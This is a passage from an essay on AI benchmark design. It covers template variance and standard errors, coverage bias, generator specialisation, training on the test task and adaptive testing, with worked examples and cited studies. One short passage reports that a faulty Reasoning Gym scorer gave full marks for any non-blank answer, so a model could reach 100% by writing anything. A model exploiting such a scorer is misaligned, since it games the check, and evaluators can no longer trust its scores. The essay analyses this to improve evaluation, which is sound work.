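Suppose a model averages 75% and its success rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 between templates. Then $\sigma_B^2 = 0.04$. A single right-or-wrong item has a total variance of $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$, which leaves $\sigma_W^2 = 0.1475$. With 100 templates and 50 items each,

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{0.04}{100} + \frac{0.1475}{5000} = 0.00040 + 0.00003 = 0.00043$$

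and the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. The formula for 5,000 independent items would have given 0.6. To find out how many independent items would be as informative, divide 0.1875 by the error variance before rounding (0.0004295), which gives 437.

| Templates | Items per template | Items in total | Standard error (points) | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.3 | 100 |
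| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 342 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 2.1 | 437 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 2.0 | 467 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 1,712 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.6 | 5,000 |

Increasing the number of items from 5,000 to 100,000 with the same templates barely reduces the error, and no number of seeds brings it below 2.0 points. Spreading 5,000 items over 500 templates halves the error.

The result depends on how much the templates differ. With a standard deviation of 0.1 between them, the 5,000 items would be equivalent to 1,384 independent ones, and with 0.3 to only 204. Benchmark makers can calculate the standard error without guessing how much the templates differ. They can average the results within each template and compute the standard error from those 100 averages, treating each as one observation. This includes both sources of variation.

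Generating many items per template can show whether a model's errors are concentrated in some templates or spread across all of them, which the error variance does not reveal. Imagine two models that both average 75% on 100 templates. The first always solves 75 of them and never solves the other 25, while the second solves each template three times out of four. A fixed test that asked one question per template, once, could not distinguish the models, but fifty versions of each question would. The first model is unable to solve certain kinds of problem, while the second makes careless errors everywhere, and a developer would want to treat these faults differently. The 5,000 items are equivalent to exactly 100 independent items for the first model and to 5,000 for the second.

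The standard error also depends on what the score is meant to estimate. If it is only the generator score, the average over these 100 templates, then the templates are not a sample, so the first term drops out and the standard error is 0.5 points. The 2.1 points are the uncertainty about a wider population of templates from which these 100 might have come. Psychometricians make the same choice when they treat the difficulties of test questions as fixed or random. A reader who takes a score as evidence about "school mathematics" is treating the templates as a sample and should use the larger error.

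Even the larger error is valid only if the templates are a random sample of that population. McDonald suspects that questions written by people don't meet this condition. He conjectures that writers commonly produce their best questions first, and that later ones belong less clearly to the domain and begin to fall into separate groups. If this is also true of templates, the next 100 would not behave like the first 100, and the calculation would be too optimistic.

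One way to find out is a "duplicate experiment", which Lee Cronbach proposed in 1971 and Linn recommends. Two teams receive the same description of the domain and independently build a test from it. For two benchmarks like the one above, the difference between a model's scores would have a standard error of 2.9 points from chance alone. A ten-point difference would indicate that the description left many choices to each team. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because two teams with similar training can overlook the same things.

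### What the standard error leaves out

A standard error describes how much the score would vary over repeated draws. It does not include the error from omitting tasks that could never be drawn. This error is a form of bias, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

Suppose a generator covers 70% of a domain, sampling that part in proportion, and a model scores 95% on its items. However precisely the designer measures that 95%, without other evidence the model's score over the whole domain could be anywhere from 66.5%, if it fails everything the generator leaves out, to 96.5%, if it solves all of it. Reporting the result as "95%, plus or minus 0.1" would therefore be accurate for the generator's items but badly misleading about the whole domain.

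The words "in due proportion" matter as well. Suppose the covered part consists of equal amounts of easy and hard tasks, but nine in ten of the generator's items are easy, perhaps because easy templates are quicker to write. A model that solves 99% of the easy ones and 59% of the hard ones gets

$$0.9 \times 99\% + 0.1 \times 59\% = 95\%$$

With equal weights it would get 79%. Its domain score would then lie between 55.3% and 85.3%, so the true score could be outside the earlier range of 66.5% to 96.5%. If the correct proportions are known, reweighting the existing results can correct this part of the bias. Someone could find defensible proportions for arithmetic in a school syllabus, but nobody has them for programming or reasoning in general.

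Both ranges allow for the worst case, and results from other tests may justify much narrower ones.

### Templates and source problems in existing benchmarks

GSM-Symbolic, the 2024 benchmark that puts new values into school mathematics problems, has the same layout as the worked example. It has 100 templates, each made from one GSM8K problem, and 50 versions of each template. GSM-Symbolic groups these 5,000 items into 50 sets, each with one version of every problem, and measures how much a model's score varies between sets.

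That variation reflects only the choice of seeds, because all 50 sets use the same 100 templates. With the figures from the worked example, scores would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points between sets. Their average would have a standard error of only 0.5 points as an estimate of performance on the 100 templates, but it would still be uncertain by 2.1 points as an estimate of performance in school mathematics.

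The benchmark's best-known finding was that models did worse when only the numbers changed. Both scores come from the same problem templates, so differences between templates largely cancel, and 100 templates measure the drop more precisely than they measure general skill. However, the original test contains only one version of each problem, so a model that scores 75% has a chance error of about 3.8 points on those 100 originals, even if nothing has leaked. A three-point drop in one such model could easily be chance. A drop across many models is harder to attribute to chance, but they all faced the same originals, and if those happened to have easier numbers than the new versions, every model's score would fall. The scores come from 2024 models that newer ones have since replaced, but the design lesson will stay relevant for longer.

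BeyondBench, by Srivastava and colleagues, is broader in some respects. Each task can generate a huge number of problems, which matters for contamination, but coverage depends on the much smaller number of tasks and variations. The benchmark has 29 easy tasks, such as basic arithmetic and statistics, 5 medium tasks with 49 variations, and 10 hard tasks with 68 variations. Counting each easy task once gives at most 146 patterns, or 44 if variations of a task are too similar to count separately.

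The choice between these counts can decide whether one model is better than another. On the hard tasks, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 33.37% and Llama-3.3-70B 27.16%, a difference of 6.2 points. Suppose, as a guess, that this difference varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the 68 variations are independent evidence, the standard error is at least 2.4 points and the difference is probably real. If only the 10 tasks are independent, the standard error is at least 6.3 points, and a different choice of ten hard puzzles could easily have reversed the order. Which count is closer to the truth depends on how much the difference between the models changes across variations of the same task. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.21%, which is far enough ahead to lead on either count.

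Srivastava and colleagues evaluated all 101 models three times to make the results statistically robust. Repetition reduces the variation within tasks, but it can't measure how the models would compare on an eleventh hard task.

A third approach rewrites existing coding problems. In *DyCodeEval*, Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025) use several language-model agents to change a problem's setting while keeping its core logic. A question about sorting a shop's orders by price might become one about sorting patients by age. They applied the method to two existing datasets and tested 18 code models. *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* instead describes a method that alters the programs a model has to read or reason about, without changing what the programs do. Renaming a variable is a simple change of this type.

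For these benchmarks, the source problems take the place of templates. If a dataset has 150 problems and a program rewrites each one a hundred times, there are 15,000 items, but $T$ is still 150. With the variances from the worked example, the standard error cannot fall below 1.6 points. The bias is the same as in the original dataset. If that dataset has no problem about handling simultaneous users, no rewriting that preserves the logic will create one. The rewriting must preserve the logic because otherwise the known answer or the existing tests would no longer be valid.

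Rewriting is better suited to the narrower question of whether a model can still solve a familiar problem when its appearance changes. *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* reports that all ten models it tested did significantly worse on the altered programs, and that the ranking of some models shifted dramatically. One explanation is that the models had memorised the originals. Another is that automatic alterations can produce awkward code that programmers seldom write, which would make the problems harder even for a model that had never seen the originals. Applying the same alterations to problems written after the models' training data ends could separate the two explanations. If scores fell just as far on those problems, memorisation would not be the cause.

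The changed rankings are a reason not to assume that rewritten items measure the same ability more purely. If two versions of a benchmark have identical logic but rank the models differently, at least one ranking depends on surface features of the items. The old ranking might reflect leaked answers, or the new one might reflect a particular style of alteration. A program that changes the story around a problem could produce a third ranking. More rewrites in one style would make its ranking more stable without showing which style best represents the programming people want done.

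## Learning the generator instead of the skill

A model can score high on generated items because it has memorised them, because it has the wider skill the test is meant to measure, or because of generator specialisation. Generator specialisation is skill at one generator's items that does not carry over to the wider task those items represent.

Suppose a program generates questions by changing the name, object and numbers in the template "Anna has *a* apples and buys *b* more. How many does she have?" A model could answer these questions correctly by recalling answers from its training data, by adding any two numbers it finds in the text, or by working out what happens in the story.

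| What the model has learned | Published items | Items with new seeds | "Anna has 12 apples and eats 5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published answers | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| To add the two numbers | Right | Right | Wrong |
| To follow the story | Right | Right | Right |

Testing a model on questions generated from new seeds reveals whether it memorised the answers, provided the generator can produce many more questions than have leaked. But if every question is about buying apples, a model that can add any two numbers and a model that relies on the story will both answer correctly. Telling them apart requires a question the generator cannot produce.

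Some designers publish one set of seeds and keep another secret. If a later model does significantly better on the published set, those items have probably leaked into its training data. With 500 independent items in each set and scores around 75%, the difference has a standard error of 2.7 points, so a leak that raises the score by less than about five points would be hard to detect. The comparison can't show whether a model has specialised in the generator, because specialisation raises scores on both sets equally.

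### Four video games

Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) tested agents both on new levels from a generator and on levels from outside it (*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*). They studied the levels that people had made for four simple arcade games, then wrote level generators for those games. The generators could produce about $10^8$ levels at low difficulty and $10^{24}$ at high difficulty. The agents were neural networks that took only the pixels on the screen as input and learned by trial and error, with the game's points as their reward.

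Agents trained on fixed levels mostly memorised them. In Zelda, where the player has to find a key and leave a maze, an agent trained on one human-made level scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level. On hard generated levels it scored 0.51 out of 6.87. On three of the other four human-made levels it did worse than an agent that pressed buttons at random.

Justesen and colleagues then gave the agents a new generated level every time they played. Some agents always got levels of the same difficulty. Others got adaptive difficulty, which rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the more successful method for each game, with scores as a share of the maximum.

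| Game | Training | New hard generated levels | Five human-made levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs | Adaptive | 57% | 0% on all five |
| Solarfox | Constant difficulty | 63% | 45% to 76% |
| Zelda | Adaptive | 66% | 11% to 47% |
| Boulderdash | Constant difficulty | 28% | 10% to 20% |

In Frogs, the player crosses roads and rivers to reach the top of the screen. The agent won more than half of the hard levels it had never seen, so it had not simply memorised levels. However, it never won a human-made level. In Solarfox, where the player collects gems and dodges fireballs, the agent's skill carried over well.

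To look for an explanation, Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 hard levels per game and mapped them so that similar levels were close together. The human-made Solarfox levels fell within groups of generated ones. The generator could not produce one of the human-made Frogs levels, which had a river on the player's starting row. The other four Frogs levels were near a small group of generated levels, and it is not clear why the agent lost those too. Perhaps the generator produced such levels too rarely for the agent to get much practice on them.

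The scores probably exaggerate the contrast between the two games. Frogs gives its single point only for a win, so an agent that nearly gets across scores zero, whereas Solarfox gives points for each gem. The Solarfox result also comes from a single training run.

A year later, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, by Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on new ones. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. Because the test levels came from the same generator, the experiment shows how many levels an agent needs before it stops memorising them, but not whether it has learned the game.

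### A robot in four kinds of map

In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) measured how well navigation skills transfer between map generators. They trained simulated robots to reach a goal without hitting anything, using maps from four generators. One scattered obstacles over open ground, one built mazes, and one connected random points with corridors. The fourth, Wave Function Collapse, assembled tiles into layouts such as warehouses and caverns. They tested each robot on 1,000 new maps from every generator and averaged the results over three training runs.

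| Generator used in training | Success on new maps from it | Average success on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 99.5% | 34.5% |
| Mazes | 75.1% | 64.0% |
| Corridors | 96.9% | 75.0% |
| Wave Function Collapse | 93.4% | 83.7% |

The robot with the best score on its own generator did worst elsewhere. It reached the goal in 3.3% of mazes and crashed in nearly all the rest. An evaluator would not have discovered this by testing it on more maps of scattered obstacles.

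Training on Wave Function Collapse, the most varied generator, carried over best to the other generators' maps. This is evidence that variety helps, but it is weakened by the fact that Wave Function Collapse can also produce labyrinths and fields of obstacles, so the other generators' maps were not entirely new to that robot.

Jestel and colleagues also trained a robot on all four generators at once. It succeeded on 91.5% of maps on average and did about as well on each type as the robot trained only on that type. So learning several generators need not make a robot worse at each one. But there was no fifth generator to test whether the robot could handle maps from a new generator. When they put the trained system into a real robot, it crossed a cluttered arena reliably but had trouble with dead ends in a maze-like layout.

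### Language models that practise on generated problems

Developers now also train language models on generated problems, often from the same programs that supply test items. In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) published more than 100 generators for problems in algebra, logic, geometry, games and other areas, each with a program that checks the answers. They used these to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, the program checks its answer, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

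The model often improved on problems from generators it had not trained on. After training on algorithmic problems, its accuracy rose from 24% to 53% in algebra and from 1% to 23% in geometry. On text versions of Chollet's grid puzzles, however, its accuracy fell from 6.5% to about 4.2% after training on either algebra or games.

All of these generators belong to one library, so some of the improvement may come from learning the library's answer format, particularly where a model started near zero. Established benchmarks are a harder test, and the results on them were mixed. Stojanovski and colleagues gave two models much the same training on the library's mathematical problems. On the school problems of GSM8K, each model gained 0.5 points, which is well within chance. On the harder problems of MATH, Qwen rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 45.1% to 46.2%,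 which could also be chance.

Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, compared four collections of generators, including Reasoning Gym and a new one of their own with 50 generators. They continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on ordinary text and instructions, but replaced a fifth of that material with generated problems and their correct answers. They then tested the model on outside benchmarks. DROP asks questions about paragraphs, and answering them often requires arithmetic. LogiQA tests logic, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions (it is unrelated to Chollet's corpus). They also used the algorithmic tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of difficult tasks.

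| Generated problems added | DROP | LogiQA | ARC-Challenge | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning Core | 41.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 45.3 |
| Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 40.7 |
| SynLogic | 32.5 | 47.1 | 49.7 | 41.6 |
| Procedural Warmup | 31.3 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 42.3 |

Three of the four collections lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard, even though its algorithmic tasks are close to what such generators produce. Only Reasoning Core improved all four scores. The comparison favours it somewhat, because it was designed for this kind of training, whereas Reasoning Gym and SynLogic were made mainly for reinforcement learning. Sileo and colleagues, who designed Reasoning Core, do not know whether the pattern would hold for much larger models.

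Sileo and colleagues also trained a smaller model on one Reasoning Gym task at a time. It almost mastered 6 of the 95 tasks, but its outside results improved most after training on tasks where it ended with a middling score. They suggest that a near-perfect score may reflect "mastery of a narrow output space", which is close to a definition of generator specialisation.

A model can also learn to exploit a faulty scoring program. Sileo and colleagues found serious defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks. In one, the scorer gave full marks for any answer that wasn't blank, so a model trained on that task could score 100% on fresh seeds by writing anything.

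### When practice stops carrying over

If a model increasingly specialises in the generator during training, its score on the generator should keep rising after outside results have stopped improving. *LegoEnv* (2026), which describes a way to build practice environments for AI agents from reusable parts, reports this pattern in a 27-billion-parameter model trained on 1,516 of these environments. By step 40, the model's pass rate on an outside test had risen from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3%. It stayed in that range while the model's reward in the training environments kept rising. The outside improvement was too small to be statistically significant, so it is uncertain how much the training carried over to the outside test, even at the start.

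In a related experiment, supervised training on these environments made two weaker models worse at recognising requests they should decline. Their scores on that part of an outside test fell by five to eight points. Every request in the training environments asked the agent to change something, so declining never earned a reward. A test on fresh environments from the same generator would not have revealed this drop, because it would also have lacked requests that the agent should decline.

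*PuzzleCraft* (2025) trained models that process images on generated puzzles, such as reassembling a cut-up photograph or working out how far one had been rotated. Training on one type of puzzle improved performance on that type but lowered it on the others. Training on a mixture of types reduced the problem, but there was still no reliable way to predict which skills would carry over.

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), by contrast, practice on logic puzzles helped with difficult mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model received its final training on puzzles alone, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning. The share of olympiad-level problems in OlymMATH-Hard that it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. No puzzle generator could have produced these problems. However, a model can improve on this measure by varying its attempts more, without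 becoming more likely to succeed on any one of them.

### Training on the test task

Fixed tests have a similar problem. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training, even if no test items leak. For example, a developer might add multiple-choice questions to the training data because important benchmarks use them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

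Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, around the time developers began to report training models on tasks similar to those in benchmarks. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on similar tasks. The older models improved much more, and the differences between old and new were no longer statistically significant.

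Memorised items are unlikely to be the main explanation. On two other tests, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models had no visible advantage in the tests' usual format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as MMLU-style multiple choice, the newer models did better than the older ones. If they had memorised the answers, they should have had an advantage in both formats.

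It is less clear that the newer models lacked the wider skill. The extra training for GSM8K was about 600,000 mathematics examples, which may well have taught the older models some mathematics. The newer ones might have learned it earlier. The MMLU result is better evidence of a difference in familiarity, because most of the extra training for it was reading comprehension, which can teach a model how to handle multiple-choice questions but not much law or chemistry.

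*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) largely avoids this difficulty. Its method gives a model one question with its correct answer, then trains it on the benchmark's other questions without their answers. This training treats the model's most common answer to each question as correct. It can make the model's answers more consistent and better suited to the format, but it supplies almost no new information about mathematics.

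Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further in reasoning. Before the practice, these versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared. Models that had learned from the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage, so familiarity did not explain every improvement. Wang and Heckel also let models practise on half of a benchmark's questions and tested them on the other half, where they did almost as well. The models had therefore adapted to the type of question and not just to the particular questions.

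Developers can also aim at a benchmark much earlier in training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that selects training data by ranking web documents on their similarity to benchmark questions. Even the highest-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the questions, so a search for copied items would find little. Replacing the questions with new ones of the same kind would not remove the advantage gained from this selection.

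A public generator makes this kind of preparation easier because it can produce any amount of training data with exactly the same item distribution as the test. By contrast, preparing a model for a fixed test requires finding material that resembles it.

### Chollet's case for making tasks by hand

This was one of Chollet's reasons for making most of his puzzles by hand. He argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence unless the tester knows how much practice produced it. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills. A developer with unlimited practice problems can get a high score even from a system that learns very inefficiently. He therefore recommends that a benchmark "should avoid tasks for which new data can be generated at will".

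Chollet's objection depends on what the test is for. A company that wants software to add up invoices can reasonably train it on a billion generated invoices without caring how efficiently it learned. Chollet wants to measure the ability to cope with tasks that neither the system nor its developer has seen. For that purpose, the developer's knowledge of the generator is a problem even if every seed is secret.

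He still sees a use for generators. He suggests that a future version of his test could let the system request new examples of a puzzle from a generator until it could solve the puzzle reliably. The score would depend on how much feedback the system needed. Practice would then be part of what the test measures, and the tester would control it.

Making tasks by hand has drawbacks too. Chollet acknowledges that it is slow and may produce little variety, and that many of his own 1,000 puzzles may overlap in concept. It also protects less against practice than he hoped, because other researchers have since written generators that imitate his puzzles.

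### When learning the generator is learning the skill

Under the amended premise 3 of the relocation argument, a score supports wider conclusions only with separate evidence. One could object that a sufficiently varied generator makes this evidence unnecessary, because if every shortcut fails on some of the generator's items, a model can do well only by learning the skill.

This is plausible for narrow skills. A model that adds any two numbers it finds will solve every problem about buying apples, but if half the problems are about eating them, it will fail those. Adding pairs of random twenty-digit numbers seems to require some correct method of adding, because there are far too many pairs to memorise. Sileo and colleagues apply the same idea to planning. Their generator creates a new set of actions and rules each time, so a model can't rely on the peculiarities of one fixed world, such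 as the blocks on a table used in other tests.

The objection might also apply to whole collections of generators. In Procgen, agents stopped memorising levels once they had trained on enough of them. A model that trains on enough generators might learn something more general instead of specialising in each one. The advantage that Jestel and colleagues found for varied maps fits this idea. So does a smaller result from Sileo and colleagues, who found that most scores on outside tests fell when they cut Reasoning Gym down to 50 selected tasks. But nobody knows how many generators would be enough. Agents in Procgen sometimes needed 10,000 levels, and the largest collections here have around a hundred generators. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a generator contains more variety than a single level and language models already know a great deal before this training starts.

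The experiments refute any version of premise 3 on which skill never carries over from one generator to another. They don't refute the amended version, because in each case researchers learned that skill had carried over by testing the model on something else. The robot trained on Wave Function Collapse maps succeeded on 93.4% of those maps, 93.5% of corridor maps and 58.9% of mazes. The first score would have been consistent with much better or much worse results on either of the other two. Even with addition, we can be confident that a high score reflects the skill because we know which shortcuts are possible, and nobody has a complete list of shortcuts for a collection of logic puzzles and board games.

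The amount of practice also matters. If two models score 90% on a generator and only one has trained on it, the score is better evidence of wider skill in the model that has not. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a model has trained on the generator. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving both models the same practice before the test. This makes the comparison fairer, but the result then applies to the models after extra training, not to the versions that people use.

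Designers can also keep whole generators secret instead of only seeds, but they then have to decide how different the secret generators should be from the public ones. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks that measures how much agents learn from practice, describes the problem with each extreme. If the practice tasks demonstrate the procedure that the test requires, an agent may improve only by reusing a template. If the practice tasks are unrelated to the test, an agent that doesn't improve may still be able to learn. *GDPevo* therefore spreads individual rules over five practice tasks and combines them in new ways in five test tasks. To do well, an agent has to recombine what it has learned, but only from rules that the designers chose.

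## Choosing items adaptively from a fixed pool

Adaptive selection picks questions for each model from a fixed pool, choosing those whose answers are hardest to predict, so the test can differ from one model to the next. Examiners already test people this way, for instance in nursing and medical licensing exams, and call it computerised adaptive testing. A strong candidate will almost certainly get the easy questions right, so asking them wastes time.

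### How an adaptive test works

Predicting answers requires a formula for how ability and difficulty determine success. Item response theory is the branch of psychometrics that supplies such formulas. In its two-parameter model, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))}$$

where $\theta$ is the test taker's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty. Both are on the same scale, which usually has its zero at the average ability and a standard deviation of 1. When ability equals difficulty, $P$ is one half. The discrimination $a$ determines how steeply the chance of success rises around that point. If $a$ is close to zero, weak and strong test takers do about equally well on the item.

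The information that an item gives about the test taker's ability is

$$I = a^2 P(1 - P)$$

and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. For $a = 1.5$, an item that matches the model's ability gives $2.25 \times 0.25 = 0.56$ units. An item two units too hard, which the model has a 5% chance of solving, gives only 0.10. A standard error of 0.3 takes about 11.1 units in total, which means 20 matched items or 110 of the hard ones.

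The test then runs as follows:

1. Many test takers answer every item in the pool, and a program estimates each item's $a$ and $b$ from their results. This is called calibration.
2. A new test taker starts with a provisional ability, usually 0.
3. The program gives the unused item with the most information at the current estimate.
4. It updates the estimate after the answer.
5. It repeats the last two steps until the standard error falls below a chosen limit or the budget runs out.

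Suppose every item has $a = 1.5$, and the program initially assumes that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a model solves an item of difficulty 0, its estimated ability rises to 0.49. The next item has a difficulty of about 0.49, and if the model fails it, the estimate drops to 0.13. Later answers change the estimate less and less.

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used this procedure to test the medical knowledge of 38 language models. Their pool was a secret bank of 2,815 multiple-choice questions, with item parameters estimated from the answers of more than 40,000 Chinese medical students. The test stopped when the standard error was 0.3 or less, which took about 37 questions, or 1.3% of the bank. The resulting estimates correlated at 0.988 with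 those from the whole bank. A high correlation is easier to get when the models differ a lot, and these ranged in size from half a billion to over 120 billion parameters.

### How many items it saves

Early work on shortening language-model benchmarks gave every model the same short list of questions. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, found that 100 curated questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, which has about 14,000. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, instead chose questions for each model. They calibrated six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, on published results from 102 models. They then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 stages of its training, so that performance ranged from almost random to fairly capable.

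The table compares Fluid Benchmarking with random samples of the same size. One random sample is scored by percentage correct and the other by estimated ability. Ranking error is the number of places between a model's predicted and actual rank on a second benchmark for the same capability. Fluctuation is how much a model's score changed between successive stages of training.

| Measure | Items | Random, percentage correct | Random, ability | Fluid Benchmarking |
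|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking error | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Ranking error | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With ten items, more than half of the improvement in ranking came from changing the scoring, which doesn't require adaptive selection. With 500 items, adaptive selection barely improved the ranking but halved the fluctuation.

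The method also delayed saturation. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, one model's percentage score stopped rising for the last 30% of its training, while its estimated ability kept rising. Adaptive selection can delay saturation only while the pool still has items that are hard for the model.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calibrated their test on more than 3,000 models and stopped it once the ability estimate was precise enough. On HellaSwag, the test used 41 of 5,600 questions, and the average error in ability was 0.157, against 0.240 for 100 random questions. Converted back into percentage correct, the errors were 2.0 and 2.4 points, so the main gain was a shorter test.

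Reports that adaptive tests need far fewer questions usually compare them with the whole benchmark, but a random sample also needs far fewer. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety tests. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen prompts out of 5,694 ranked the models almost as the full test did (rank correlation 0.91). Six random prompts reached only 0.73, but 38 random prompts reached 0.93, so both methods can leave out more than 99% of the prompts. On another test, SafetyBench, random selection needed about 556 questions to reach 0.90, while adaptive selection was still at 0.82 after 3,000.

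The advantage over random selection shrinks in other studies too. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), about ten adaptive items estimated scores on three benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 items, random samples did as well or better on five of eight benchmarks. According to *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), the main remaining weakness of random samples is that a sample that happens to be easy tends to be easy for every model. Testing more models doesn't average this error away.

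Using even slightly fewer tasks matters more when testing AI agents, because each task can take many steps. *SecProbe* (2026), which tests coding agents on security vulnerabilities, reached its target precision with 140 adaptively chosen tasks, compared with 181 randomly chosen ones. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) studied one agent as its developers kept changing it. A fixed subset of tasks, spread across difficulty levels, ranked the agent's versions slightly better than adaptive selection did at 100 tasks and slightly worse at 300.

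Calibration also takes resources. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extended adaptive testing to tasks with graded scores, such as summaries and translations. The method used 2% of the items and ranked models better than random sampling did with the same resources, but the savings made up for the calibration only after about 70 evaluations on a dataset.

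### Why coverage can shrink

An adaptive test selects its items from an existing pool, so it can cover no more than the pool does. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applied adaptive testing to SWE-bench Verified. It predicted a new agent's ability from the agent's language model and scaffold before the agent had attempted any tasks. This prediction was as accurate as an estimate based on about ten random tasks. But an agent's ability on that pool is mostly its ability to fix bugs in a few Python projects, however accurately it is estimated.

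The selected items may also cover less than the pool does. Suppose a pool has 950 algebra questions and 50 geometry questions, and skill at one is unrelated to skill at the other. The estimated ability will then reflect almost only algebra skill. Models that are strong at algebra do no better on the geometry questions than models that are weak at it, so the geometry questions get a discrimination close to zero. A question with discrimination $a = 0.2$ gives at most 0.01 units of information, so the test will almost never select it. A random sample of 100 questions would include about five on geometry.

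Avoiding items with low discrimination is often sensible, since many of them have a wrong answer key. Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions per 100 that their method chose from MMLU, compared with 0.75 per 100 chosen at random. But an item can also have low discrimination because it tests an unusual skill, and the statistic alone can't show which is the cause. Before testing began, Li and colleagues removed items whose results had a correlation below 0.1 with the total score, which could discard both kinds of item.

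*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) reports that choosing only the most informative programming tasks tends to produce a set that is too hard and whose tasks are too similar, which makes it worse at recovering the full score. Its method therefore samples from every difficulty level in proportion to the number of tasks at that level. Li and colleagues recommend similar quotas for subject matter. Quotas can make the selection match the pool's mix of tasks, but they can't add a subject that the pool lacks.

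Fluid Benchmarking better predicts rank on a second benchmark. This is the kind of evidence the amended premise 3 requires, because it links a score to performance elsewhere. It supports conclusions about, for example, knowledge questions in another format, but not about kinds of task that neither benchmark contains.

### When new models break the old order of difficulty

The two-parameter model assumes that a single ability explains all the answers, so if two questions discriminate equally, the same one is harder for every test taker. Zheng and colleagues checked this assumption on their medical students and found one dominant factor. They did not check it on the language models, and they treat a model's result only as an index of performance on that question bank. What is difficult for people can be a misleading guide to what is difficult for models. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Automated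 Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, found that models sometimes did better on questions meant to require analysis than on questions meant to require only recall.

A made-up case shows how badly an adaptive test can go wrong. Half of a large pool is arithmetic with a difficulty of −1, and the other half is proofs with a difficulty of 2, because older models did much worse on proofs. All items have $a = 1.5$. A new model solves 80% of the proofs but, because of careless errors, only 70% of the arithmetic. The test begins with arithmetic because its difficulty is closer to the starting ability estimate of 0. In most runs the test stays with arithmetic and the estimate settles at about −0.4, which implies that the model would solve fewer than 3% of the proofs. If the model gets its first four answers right, the test moves on to proofs and the estimate usually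 settles a little below 3, which implies more than 99% on arithmetic. In both cases the standard error looks small. A hundred random questions would give about 75%, with a standard error of four points, regardless of which questions were hard for older models.

Real pools have items at many levels of difficulty, so the error is usually smaller. In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in the pattern of difficulty across 66 models and 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, which people had labelled easy, medium or hard. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems and used it to predict success on the hard ones. Models released since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, solved about 25% of the hard problems, compared with a predicted 18%. On METR's agent tasks, a rise in a single ability explained most of the apparent shift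 towards harder tasks. The earlier pattern of difficulty therefore mostly held, though this evidence covers only one change in how developers train models.

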